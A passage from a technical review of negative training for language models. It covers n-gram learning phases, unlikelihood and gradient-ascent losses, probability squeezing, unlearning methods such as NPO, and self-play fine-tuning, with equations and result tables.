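Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with hundreds of n-gram rules on text the transformers had not trained on. Each rule uses up to seven previous tokens, and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. For example, one rule predicts the next token from every place in the corpus where the tokens one and three positions back match the current ones, whatever the token between them. For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's.

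The chosen rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. A fixed procedure, which uses the longest match of up to seven tokens found in the corpus, agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they give no way to predict in advance which rule will fit. The agreement is evidence of correlation, and a transformer could arrive at the same top prediction by other means.

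During training on TinyStories, the transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules of every length. They later moved away from rules using four tokens or fewer but kept approaching those using six or seven. Nguyen also compared models of different sizes after one pass through the training text. The table gives the average distance on Wikipedia between a model's predictions and the closest rule, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

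| Parameters | Up to 1 token of context | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.737 | 0.606 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
| 420 million | 0.753 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.768 | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.388 |

The larger transformers were further from rules that use two tokens of context, as a trigram model does. This is consistent with larger models' lower loss on trigram samples, because Nguyen measured distance on real text, where a larger model can use longer context that the short rules ignore. But it is evidence against interpreting that lower loss as greater reliance on trigrams.

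A model does not always improve when it moves away from short n-grams. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until it overfitted. When he gave it only the last few tokens as context, its loss eventually rose on both the training text and new text. He concludes that the model memorised long passages and lost statistics that would have helped it with new ones. A penalty on n-gram samples could push a model in this direction too.

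### From word frequency to 5-grams

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested 1,418 checkpoints, including ones from Pythia, GPT-2 and two newer non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They took about 78,000 words in natural sentences that did not occur in the training data, and correlated each model's log probabilities for these words with those of unigram to 5-gram models of its own training corpus.

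In every type of model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then with bigrams, then with progressively longer n-grams. As models came to resemble longer n-grams, they resembled shorter ones less, and this decline was greater in larger models. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps, so the evidence on size comes from transformers.

Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log probabilities from three measures together: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to the preceding words. They describe three phases:

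1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply. At its peak, the three measures explain 86% to 98% of the variation in the model's log probabilities.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-gram probability rises.
3. Both weights level off. The three measures still explain at least half of the variation, even in the largest models.

Even late in training, models gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram model alone would predict. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as overweighting frequency, but an accurate predictor might show the same pattern, because 5-gram counts are unreliable for rare sequences and good n-gram models compensate by drawing on shorter n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that models rely on n-gram statistics. In a 2025 study, Chang and Bergen found parts of Pythia models that compute bigram predictions. These parts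 persist through training, though they seem to become less effective.

The timing of the n-gram phase also depends on how one measures it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) finds that Pythia's correlation with bigrams and trigrams peaks near step 1,000, about when its loss on bigram samples reaches a temporary high. These results are compatible because words that are probable under a bigram model are often the right ones in real sentences. Learning English can therefore raise the correlation on real text while making bigram samples harder to predict.

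### Why training lingers at short contexts

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied why training often stalls before a model starts using longer contexts. In their task, each sequence comes from its own randomly drawn n-gram model, so the transformer has to work out the statistics from the sequence itself. They showed that a solution using fewer previous tokens than the task requires is a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero.

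The expected gradient for a parameter θ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_w\big(p_\theta(w)-p(w)\big)\,\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(w)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

where p_θ is the model's probability for the next token w, and p is the true probability given everything before it. Suppose that small changes to the parameters can only alter how the model responds to the last few tokens. The model then cannot correct its errors one history at a time. Only its average error over all histories with the same last few tokens matters, and that average is zero if the model has learned the correct short-context probabilities.

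The invented corpus has 60 cases of "the cabinet is" and 3 of "the cabinet are". A model that chooses between the verbs from "the cabinet" alone learns to give "is" a probability of 0.952. Each of the 60 sentences then pushes the logit for "is" up by 0.048, and each of the other 3 pushes it down by 0.952. Both totals are 2.9, so they cancel, even though the model is badly wrong in the 3 sentences with "are".

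Varre and colleagues also trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of 32 tokens from random trigram models with a vocabulary of five. At first, both attention heads in the first layer (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use) spread attention evenly. Then both concentrated on the previous token, and the loss stayed near that of a bigram model for a long time. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token before that, and the loss dropped to the trigram level.

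The result gives some support to Wick and colleagues' concern about getting stuck. However, training only slows down at these points, which are not necessarily minima, and the transformer left them without help. The proof also assumes a simplified transformer and holds only in the limit of very long sequences and very large parameters. It concerns statistics within a sequence, whereas Wick and colleagues were concerned with those of a whole corpus.

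The same reasoning suggests a limit on unlearning. If small parameter changes can alter only the model's response to the last few tokens, the unlikelihood loss can only flatten the predictions from those tokens. It cannot directly push the model to use earlier ones. A real network is rarely at exactly such a point, and if it already responds slightly to earlier tokens, the loss may strengthen that response, but this does not guarantee a quicker exit from the n-gram phase.

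Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found a similar order in ordinary training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and tracked its loss on individual validation tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period and then levelled off. They took the middle of the drop as when the model learned the token. For each token, they also found the shortest context that gave 90% of the full context's predictive performance.

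Tokens that were predictable from short contexts were learned earlier on average, and the trend continued to contexts of more than 256 tokens. Frequent tokens were also learned earlier. Wang and colleagues analysed frequency and context length separately, so frequency may explain part of the context-length trend. Neither the order in which a model learns tokens nor its correlations with n-grams show whether it still relies on short contexts later when they mislead.

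### Errors that begin early and remain

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, studied errors by training an OPT model on 100 million words and testing its checkpoints on BLiMP, which has 67 classes of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each class, they compared the perplexities of the two kinds of sentence, averaged over early and late checkpoints.

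The model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in 34 classes. In another 33 it began with the wrong preference, which it corrected in 9 and kept in 24. It never went from right to wrong. One of the 24 classes tests agreement with an attractor inside a relative clause. Manna and colleagues attribute that failure to bigrams, because the wrong verb agrees with the noun beside it. In another class, where the attractor follows a noun such as "sketch" in "a sketch of lights", the model was right from early on. Bigrams do not explain all of the lasting errors, some of which Manna and colleagues attribute to poorly matched test sentences.

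These results suggest that a model can leave the n-gram phase on average and still make errors that n-grams would predict. They may not hold for stronger models, since this one was less accurate overall than the 5-gram model in the original BLiMP study. The averaging method also lets a few very improbable sentences strongly affect whether a class counts as right or wrong.

### What a penalty could change

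If models pass through an n-gram phase and mostly leave it on their own, a penalty on n-gram samples could get them through it faster, come too late to matter, or remove a stage that later learning depends on. None of the studies of training phases included such a penalty, so the evidence about all three possibilities is indirect.

The large LSTM's lower error rate on sentences with attractors is compatible with a faster passage through the n-gram stage. But Wick and colleagues reported agreement errors only for the trained networks, so the penalty may instead have changed the final model. Wang and colleagues showed that an intervention timed to a model's stage of learning can speed up training. From step 2,000 of a new run, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster. However, they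 changed the mix of real text and did not use a penalty.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 with trigram negatives, the closest thing to a test of a late penalty, hardly changed its agreement errors. The penalty may have come too late to matter, or GPT-2 may only have learned to recognise trigram text.

The n-gram phase may be useful. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies in which attention heads that pick up patterns within a text appear only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training data. A penalty from the first training step might delay both, although this order does not prove that the heads need the n-grams. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) hypothesizes that words that often occur together help people and neural networks learn subject-verb agreement. Its experiments train small transformers on text in which noun use ranges from even to concentrated on a single noun. If the hypothesis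 is right, early unlearning could remove some of the evidence a model uses to learn agreement.

The n-gram phase is also useful for modelling how people read. Michaelov and Levy compared Pythia's predictions with eye-tracking data from people reading short passages. Pythia's probabilities best matched reading times at checkpoints where its predictions were close to those of n-gram models, and the match worsened with further training. A model trained to avoid n-gram statistics would probably be a worse model of human reading.

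One could separate the three possibilities by training copies of the same model with the penalty only early, only late, throughout, or not at all, and measuring agreement errors at every checkpoint. If the penalty made the passage faster, errors with attractors would drop earlier but reach the same final level. If the early penalty removed something useful, errors would remain higher even after the penalty ended, perhaps mostly in sentences without attractors. Manna and colleagues are investigating whether it would help to change the training strategy at the point where their model's preferences form, about a fifth of the way through training.

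## 2023 to 2026: What else changes when probability is pushed down

Penalizing one token also changes the probabilities of all the others, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In 2020 few researchers had studied this. Negative training has since become common, for example to steer chatbots away from answers that people disliked or to make models forget private data. People using it have found several side effects, mostly with losses other than the unlikelihood loss and with negative examples unlike trigram samples.

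### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose that only four words can follow "he visits the", with the invented probabilities in the table below, and that training penalises "time". The simplest method is to minimise log p, where p is the probability of "time". This reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, and researchers call it gradient ascent. Each step lowers the logit of "time" in proportion to 1−p and raises every other word's logit in proportion to that word's probability. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 on this loss and on the unlikelihood loss.

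| Word | Before | After a step on log p | After a step on −log(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum | 0.6000 | 0.6924 | 0.6010 |
| city | 0.2500 | 0.2033 | 0.2495 |
| doctor | 0.1400 | 0.1020 | 0.1396 |
| time | 0.0100 | 0.0024 | 0.0099 |

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "time" by less than 0.01 but raises that of "museum" by 0.09. Nearly all of that gain comes from "city" and "doctor", which are good words. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a single step is guaranteed to make the penalised word less probable and the most probable of the other words more probable. The remaining words tend to become less probable, especially if the model was already confident or the penalised word was already improbable.

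A short calculation explains these tendencies. If k is the penalised word and the step is small, another word j gains only if

$$p_j > \sum_i p_i^2 - p_k$$

In the example, the right side is 0.44 − 0.01 = 0.43, so only "museum" gains probability. If training penalised "museum" instead, the right side would be negative and all three other words would gain probability. Squeezing is therefore mainly a danger when the penalised output already has low probability under the model.

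The unlikelihood loss also depends only on the penalised word's probability, p, so it pushes the logits in exactly the same direction. By the gradient derived earlier, its push is p/(1−p) times as strong, or about a hundredth at p = 0.01. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds a similar safeguard to DPO by reducing the gradient for very improbable targets.

### Evidence from larger models

Much of the evidence concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and rewards it for making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. After long training, both answers often become less probable. In one experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, DPO followed ten passes of ordinary training, and even random, unrelated answers quickly became less probable. The probability moved to the model's own top choices, so a sequence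 made of the most probable token at each position kept becoming more probable, although it was not necessarily fluent text. Such models can fall into endless repetition.

A paired positive example should prevent this squeezing. If one step penalises a word and rewards another equally in the same context, the pushes on all the other logits cancel. Only the pushes on those two words remain, as in the token-level margin loss of Noji and Takamura. But two answers share a context only up to the first word where they differ, after which the squeezing can build up. The same work demonstrates this with a model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Training on random sequences made its predictions flatter, while adding an equal number of random sequences as negatives made them more peaked.

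*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for squeezing in reinforcement learning, where a model samples several solutions to a problem and training favours the correct ones over the wrong ones. The paper counted how many competition problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts, a number that should fall if the model settles on a few approaches. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,000 questions with GRPO, a standard method, lowered its average over five tests from 40.0% to 36.7%, a difference of five problems out of 150. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 34.7% to 48.0%. The paper's remedy alternates reinforcement learning with brief ordinary training on the model's own solutions, especially improbable ones. It brought the averages to 42.0% for the smaller model and 50.0% for the larger.

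More direct measurements are mixed. On one test, the average log probability of the model's greedy answers rose from −124.3 to −122.4 with GRPO and stayed at −124.3 with the remedy. But the similarity among a model's solutions was no higher after GRPO (88.2) than before (88.3). Rewarding correct solutions can also concentrate probability, so these results are compatible with squeezing but do not show that it is the cause. Huo and colleagues' proof of the effect also has a gap. In the proof, only the penalised token's logit falls, which would raise the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, whereas squeezing depends on how the update changes the other logits.

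Squeezing can sometimes help. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that penalties on improbable tokens can stop a model's predictions from becoming too spread out during reinforcement learning, and that restricting these penalties pushes training towards collapse.

### Trigram samples and squeezing

Trigram samples are less likely to cause squeezing than rejected answers are, because most of their words are locally probable. If the negative data contain the four words above in exactly the proportions the main model predicts, the pushes of gradient ascent cancel on average, but the unlikelihood loss lowers the logit of "museum" by an average of 0.30 and raises those of "city" and "doctor" by 0.17 and 0.12. Where the trigram model and the main model agree, the more likely side effect is therefore the opposite of squeezing, in which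 the main model assigns less probability to words it predicted correctly.

Squeezing can still happen after a sample has stopped making sense, where the next word is often improbable and no real text shares the context. The push there is weak, which limits squeezing, but a large negative weight removes this protection. At p = 0.01, a weight of 8 makes the push only 8% as strong as gradient ascent. The weight of 1,000 that Noji and Takamura used would make it ten times as strong.

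Training on real text at the same time also helps, at least for the text it covers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added an ordinary loss on the preferred answers to DPO. The probability of the preferred answers barely changed while that of the rejected answers dropped sharply, but there was no comparison run without the added loss. In *ECHO* (2026), an ordinary loss on the preferred answers did not prevent probability from sometimes collapsing onto tokens that were very unlikely under the original model, typically 17 to 39 nats below its top choices. The squeezing calculation does not predict this collapse because it treats each context's logits separately, whereas all contexts in a real network share parameters.

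### A loss with no floor

Gradient ascent also has no stopping point. Log p has no minimum, and the downward push on the token's logit, 1−p, approaches its maximum as p approaches zero. A token that the model has already unlearned therefore keeps receiving the strongest push.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. They used TOFU, a collection of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. With gradient ascent alone, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general ability fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. They showed that in a simple linear classifier, the parameters can drift away at a constant speed because examples the classifier has already forgotten continue to change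 them.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the current model's probability for the unwanted text y after the prompt x, π_ref is the original model's, and β controls how soon the push weakens. The loss cannot fall below zero. If ρ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the gradient is that of log π_θ multiplied by

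$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 0.1, falls to 0.54 once the text's log probability has dropped by 10 nats and to 0.013 after a drop of 50 nats. As β approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, again for a simple model, that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower with NPO than with gradient ascent. NPO combined with training on the biographies to be kept gave reasonable results when forgetting half or more of TOFU, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

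In a later comparison, training on material to be kept mattered more than the choice between these two losses. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about little-known historical topics. The first column of results shows the share of those facts that the model still gave under at least one phrasing of the question. The last column shows how often a judge preferred its answers to general questions over the original model's, counting ties as half, so 50% means equal quality.

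| Method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept facts | 2.0% | 46.8% | 22% |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 27% |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 0.0% | 56.0% | 48% |

The last method, their own, uses a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions. It shifts probability from the answers to be forgotten to a fixed reply, "No idea", and keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that gradient ascent and NPO specify only what should become less likely. Their method compares each unwanted token with its strongest alternatives and stops training once the unwanted tokens no longer dominate their alternatives in enough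 places.

Forgetting can also be superficial. Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget some facts while training it on the facts it should keep. When they then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, it again produced 51% of the facts it had seemed to forget. Shortcuts might return in the same way if someone continued to train an unlearned language model without negative samples.

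Wick and colleagues avoid the endless push on trigram negatives by using the unlikelihood loss, which has a minimum of zero, and by training on real text throughout. NPO would be awkward in their setting because a network trained from scratch has no useful original model to serve as the reference, though the trigram model could take that role. With β = 1, the loss for one sample would be 2 log(1 + p_m/p_n), where p_m and p_n are the main model's and trigram model's probabilities for the sentence. This is twice the penalty on noise samples in noise-contrastive estimation with one noise sample per real one. It would use the trigram probabilities, which the unlikelihood loss ignores, but recovering the true distribution also requires noise-contrastive estimation's matching loss on real text.

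### Too strong a push on confident tokens

The unlikelihood loss has difficulty at the other extreme, with tokens whose probability is close to 1. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, although its gradient with respect to the token's logit never exceeds 1 in size. The table compares how strongly four losses push down the penalised token's logit. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) explains squeezing with the second loss in the table, which minimises the probability itself.

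| Loss | Push at p=0.01 | Push at p=0.5 | Push at p=0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| −log(1−p) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1/(2−p) | 0.0025 | 0.11 | 0.0097 |

Pei and colleagues introduced the last of these losses to stop training from pushing probability down hardest on punctuation and fixed phrases, where the model's confidence is usually justified.

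Their method, Negative Self-Distillation, trains a model on mathematics questions without using the answers. For each question:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It then writes an instruction designed to cause a plausible mistake, such as to act like a student with a particular bad habit.
3. Two frozen copies of the original model compute the probability of every token in the solution, one with the instruction (π_neg) and one without it (π_ref).
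4. Training penalises the tokens that the instruction made more probable, and discourages the model from moving far from its original predictions.

For a token with probability p under the current model, the loss is

$$\frac{G}{2-p}+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p},\qquad G=\max(0,\;\pi_{\text{neg}}-\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with λ = 0.01. The second term works as an anchor. If the bad instruction raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss for that token is lowest at p ≈ 0.026, so the push stops there. Without the anchor, the lowest point would be zero. In an experiment without it, training collapsed after about 120 steps.

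Across seven mathematics tests, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points. Training the models to imitate copies of themselves that could see the correct solution raised it by about one point or less at each size. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 23.8% to 35.8%. The model also used words such as "Wait", which often introduce a second look at a step, about twice as frequently.

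It is less clear that the model improved by unlearning particular mistakes, because the method worked almost as well when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The method also selected tokens imperfectly. On average, it still gave tokens that reflect writing style 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that carry the mathematics, compared with 5.4 times for the imitation method.

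The push on confident tokens fully affects trigram negatives, because every word of a sample receives a penalty, including many that any competent model would predict. Training on real text limits the damage but does not remove it, as the "Hong Kong" example showed. A similar filter could help, but it would need a suitable comparison. Suppose the filter penalised a word only when the trigram model gave it a higher probability than the main model did. After "the keys to the cabinet", a main model that had fully adopted the shortcut would give "is" the same 0.06 as the trigram model, so the filter would remove the penalty where it was needed. Comparing the trigram model with a separate, stronger language model would avoid this, provided the stronger model did not share the shortcut.

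### Learning from penalised text

A model can also learn the content of text that it is trained to avoid. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, demonstrated this with Pythia-160M and made-up passwords. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. There were 2,560 penalised passwords, each repeated 60 times, and training had three phases:

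1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO taught it to prefer random passwords to the penalised ones after "regular", with half of the network frozen.
3. The model learned to produce 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued. It never received training to produce the other 5%.

After "reverse", the model nevertheless gave the tokens of those remaining passwords a probability 13% above chance, averaged over eight runs. That is about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8%, so guessing a whole password was still practically impossible. Roger reported the most favourable moment of the third phase, which could exaggerate the effect. But random passwords, which training did not repeat, stayed slightly below chance by the same measure.

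The model had to store a specific password to make it improbable, and the third phase taught it to make stored passwords probable instead. The effect needed both the prefixes and the frozen layers. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out. Roger also notes that someone who can see a model's logits could look for secrets among the tokens with unusually low logits.

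Trigram negatives carry little risk of this kind. They contain no secrets that are absent from the real text, and the main model keeps seeing new samples rather than the same ones 60 times. It could still store the trigram model's general pattern. A network that learns to recognise "the cabinet is" as typical of negative data still represents the fact that "is" usually follows "the cabinet", and later training or an unusual prompt might make it use that knowledge again.

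### Image classifiers told to forget a class

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, report that negative training unintentionally removed a shortcut. They trained image classifiers on data where the background nearly always matched the class, such as water behind waterbirds, then used gradient ascent to make a classifier forget one class. The classifier was slow to forget images with the usual background. On images with an unusual background, its loss first rose and then fell sharply, meaning that it recognised some images of the supposedly forgotten class better than before.

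Kwon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the background from the network's internal representation. Its accuracy dropped considerably after unlearning. They conclude that the network had mainly lost the background shortcut and kept the real features of the class, because the shortcut was the most prominent thing it had learned.

Their accuracy figures fit this account less well. After gradient ascent on the bird images, the classifier still recognised 36% of the forgotten class's training images in one background group and 7% in the other. The 36% must be for the usual background, because nearly all the images had that background and the average over all images was 35%. Results on the two other collections follow the same pattern. A classifier that had replaced the shortcut with real features would do about equally well on both groups. Gradient ascent seems more likely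 to have weakened both the shortcut and the real features, leaving the network still heavily reliant on the background.

For sequence models, the result supports the idea that a penalty can weaken an easy, dominant regularity. Trigram samples may suit this better than the bird images did, because the penalised images contained both the background and the bird, whereas a sample such as "the keys to the cabinet is" contains the shortcut and breaks the agreement rule. However, the samples also contain many short, correct sentences, where the penalty applies to the rule too. In the image experiments, the shortcut weakened as a by-product of failing to forget the class, and accuracy on that class did not need to be preserved. A language model, by contrast, has to keep its local word statistics for the many sentences where they are right.

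The internal test would also apply to subject-verb agreement. One could train simple classifiers on a language model's representation just before the verb to predict whether the subject and the nearest noun are each singular or plural, then compare models trained with and without trigram negatives. If unlearning works as intended, the subject's number should remain easy to predict, while the nearest noun's may become harder.

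## 2022 to 2026: Negatives drawn from the strong model itself

Several methods successfully use negatives drawn from the main model itself. Such negatives, which Sandbank's repeated sampling also uses, are as close to real text as that model can make them, whereas a trigram model is much weaker than the network that unlearns its samples. The methods succeed even though the 4-gram negatives of 2020 did worse than trigram ones, which suggests that negatives this close to real text should do harm.

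### Checking the outputs with a classifier

Many of a strong model's outputs are good, so one option is to find the bad ones first. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, did this with chatbots. They trained a chatbot on good and bad replies, had it write new ones, labelled these with a classifier and trained it again on the enlarged collection. For each token of a bad reply, they sampled an alternative from the chatbot's own most probable tokens and compared the two logits:

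$$\log\big(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

Here s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ is the logit of the alternative. The unlikelihood loss raises the logits of all other tokens, whereas this loss raises only that of the alternative. The alternative need not be right, though, and after "the keys to the cabinet" it could be a comma instead of "are".

A safety classifier then rated the chatbots' replies to offensive messages. The share it rated safe was 59.4% for the original chatbot, 86.7% after unlikelihood training, 94.5% after one round with the new loss and 99.9% after further training on labelled replies. The last figure probably overstates the improvement, because the same classifier had labelled the training replies, but the method's replies also scored better on a separate toxicity detector.

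### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, did without the classifier. Their method, SPIN, treats every answer from the model's previous version as a negative, good or bad. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and repeated three steps:

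1. The current version answers 50,000 UltraChat prompts.
2. A new version learns to prefer the UltraChat answers to these.
3. The new version becomes the current one.

The paper calls the UltraChat answers human, but OpenAI's models wrote them.

If y is the UltraChat answer to a prompt and y′ the old version's answer, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-D}\big),\qquad D=\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y')}{p_{\text{old}}(y')}$$

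This is the DPO loss with the model's own answer in place of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues avoided the simpler loss −D because, like the loss used in gradient ascent, it has no minimum.

Training stops when the old version matches the data. In that case y and y′ come from the same distribution, so D averages zero whatever the new version does. Because the loss is convex in D, its average is then at least its value at D = 0, which is 0.69. The old version already achieves this, so no new version can improve on it. If the old version does not match the data, some value of λ makes a better version possible.

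Chen and colleagues also derived the ideal result of one round:

$$p_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In the earlier two-word example, word A has a true probability of 0.1 and the negative model gives it 0.7. SPIN with λ = 1 brings the probability to exactly 0.1, whereas the unlikelihood loss gave 0.20. If the true and negative-model probabilities are both 0.9, SPIN leaves the word at 0.9, while the unlikelihood loss lowers it to 0.5. SPIN avoids this drop because its loss includes the old version's probabilities. The experiments used λ = 0.1, for which the formula would almost eliminate word A in the first case, so the short training runs presumably stopped far from the theoretical optimum.

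Over four rounds, the average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The largest gains were on mathematics problems (26.8 to 39.0) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (43.7 to 54.9), while general knowledge fell by about a point. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat instead lowered the average to 57.2, and DPO with 62,000 extra preference pairs reached 61.3.

The last round added only 0.2 points, but Chen and colleagues had made each training step smaller by then. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and also raised λ to 5 for the last one. The small gain therefore does not show that the model had matched the data.

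The model learned to give a disclaimer more easily than it learned to be cautious about figures. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the original model gave percentages that it had probably made up, while the UltraChat answer began by saying that it had no current data. After one round, the model began the same way and gave no percentages. After three rounds, however, its answer about the economy of Horsham opened with a similar disclaimer but then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place.

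### Later tests of SPIN

Three later papers tested SPIN against their own variants: *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table gives SPIN's average score after each round. Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

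| Experiment | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *SPACE* (Mistral-7B) | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Triplets* (Zephyr-7B) | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Li and colleagues (Qwen3-4B) | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 64.8 | – | – |

In the second and third experiments, SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. Both papers attribute the decline to the loss. If the model's answer is identical to the real one, D is zero whatever the new version does, so the loss is the same for every model. This doesn't hold for a model that only matches the data's distribution, because its answers still differ from the real ones and the convex loss still penalises any change.

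Noise is a more likely cause. Once the model's answers are about as good as the real ones, it can only lower the loss further by memorising which answer came from the collection. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about prompts where the real answer is no better than the model's. In their tests, however, SPIN mostly kept improving over three rounds, although it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 64.9 on Qwen3-4B. Their variant, which pulls the log ratios towards fixed targets to stop them growing without limit, reached 66.7.

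A second complaint is that SPIN rewards only the difference between the scores of the real answer and the model's own. In the *SPACE* experiments, real answers became less probable during training, and the gap widened only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that for nearly half the examples, the log ratio favoured one answer while the probability favoured the other. This is less worrying than it sounds, since even a model that matched the data perfectly would give the real answer a lower probability than its own about half the time.

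SPACE replaces the paired loss with noise-contrastive estimation, using samples from the previous version of the model as the noise. Its average score rose in each of five rounds, from 48.4 to 52.4. The ideal solution is the data distribution, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so any advantage must come from how the method behaves with limited data or from the path training takes.

The triplet method, T-SPIN, adds the first model's answers as a fixed comparison, so the model still has something to improve on when its latest answers resemble the real ones. It scored 43.5 after five rounds, compared with 41.8 without the first model's answers. T-SPIN also drops the old version's probabilities from the loss, which brings back the earlier distortion. In the first round, the ideal solution is proportional to p_data/p_old, so a word with a probability of 0.9 in both the data and the old version ends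 up with 0.5. Since T-SPIN's scores rose, its training must also have stopped well short of this solution.

### Reversing the effect of self-training

Image generators usually get worse when they train on their own output. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, made use of this. They fine-tuned a generator briefly on its own samples, which changed its weights from θ to θ_s, and then moved the original weights the opposite way:

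$$\theta_{\text{Neon}}=\theta-w\,(\theta_s-\theta)$$

For a small change, this is equivalent to gradient ascent on the samples. Unlike gradient ascent, it cannot diverge, because it is a single step whose length, w, the researcher chooses afterwards.

The method works when the samples exaggerate the model's existing errors. Suppose that 60% of the real pictures show dogs and 40% cats, but the generator gives dogs a probability of 70%. Generators usually run with settings that favour probable outputs. If these settings square the probabilities, 84% of the samples will be dogs. Fine-tuning on them moves the generator from 70% towards 84%, further from the correct 60%. If it reaches 84%, subtracting half of the change in the logit (w = 0.5) from the original logit gives 60%.

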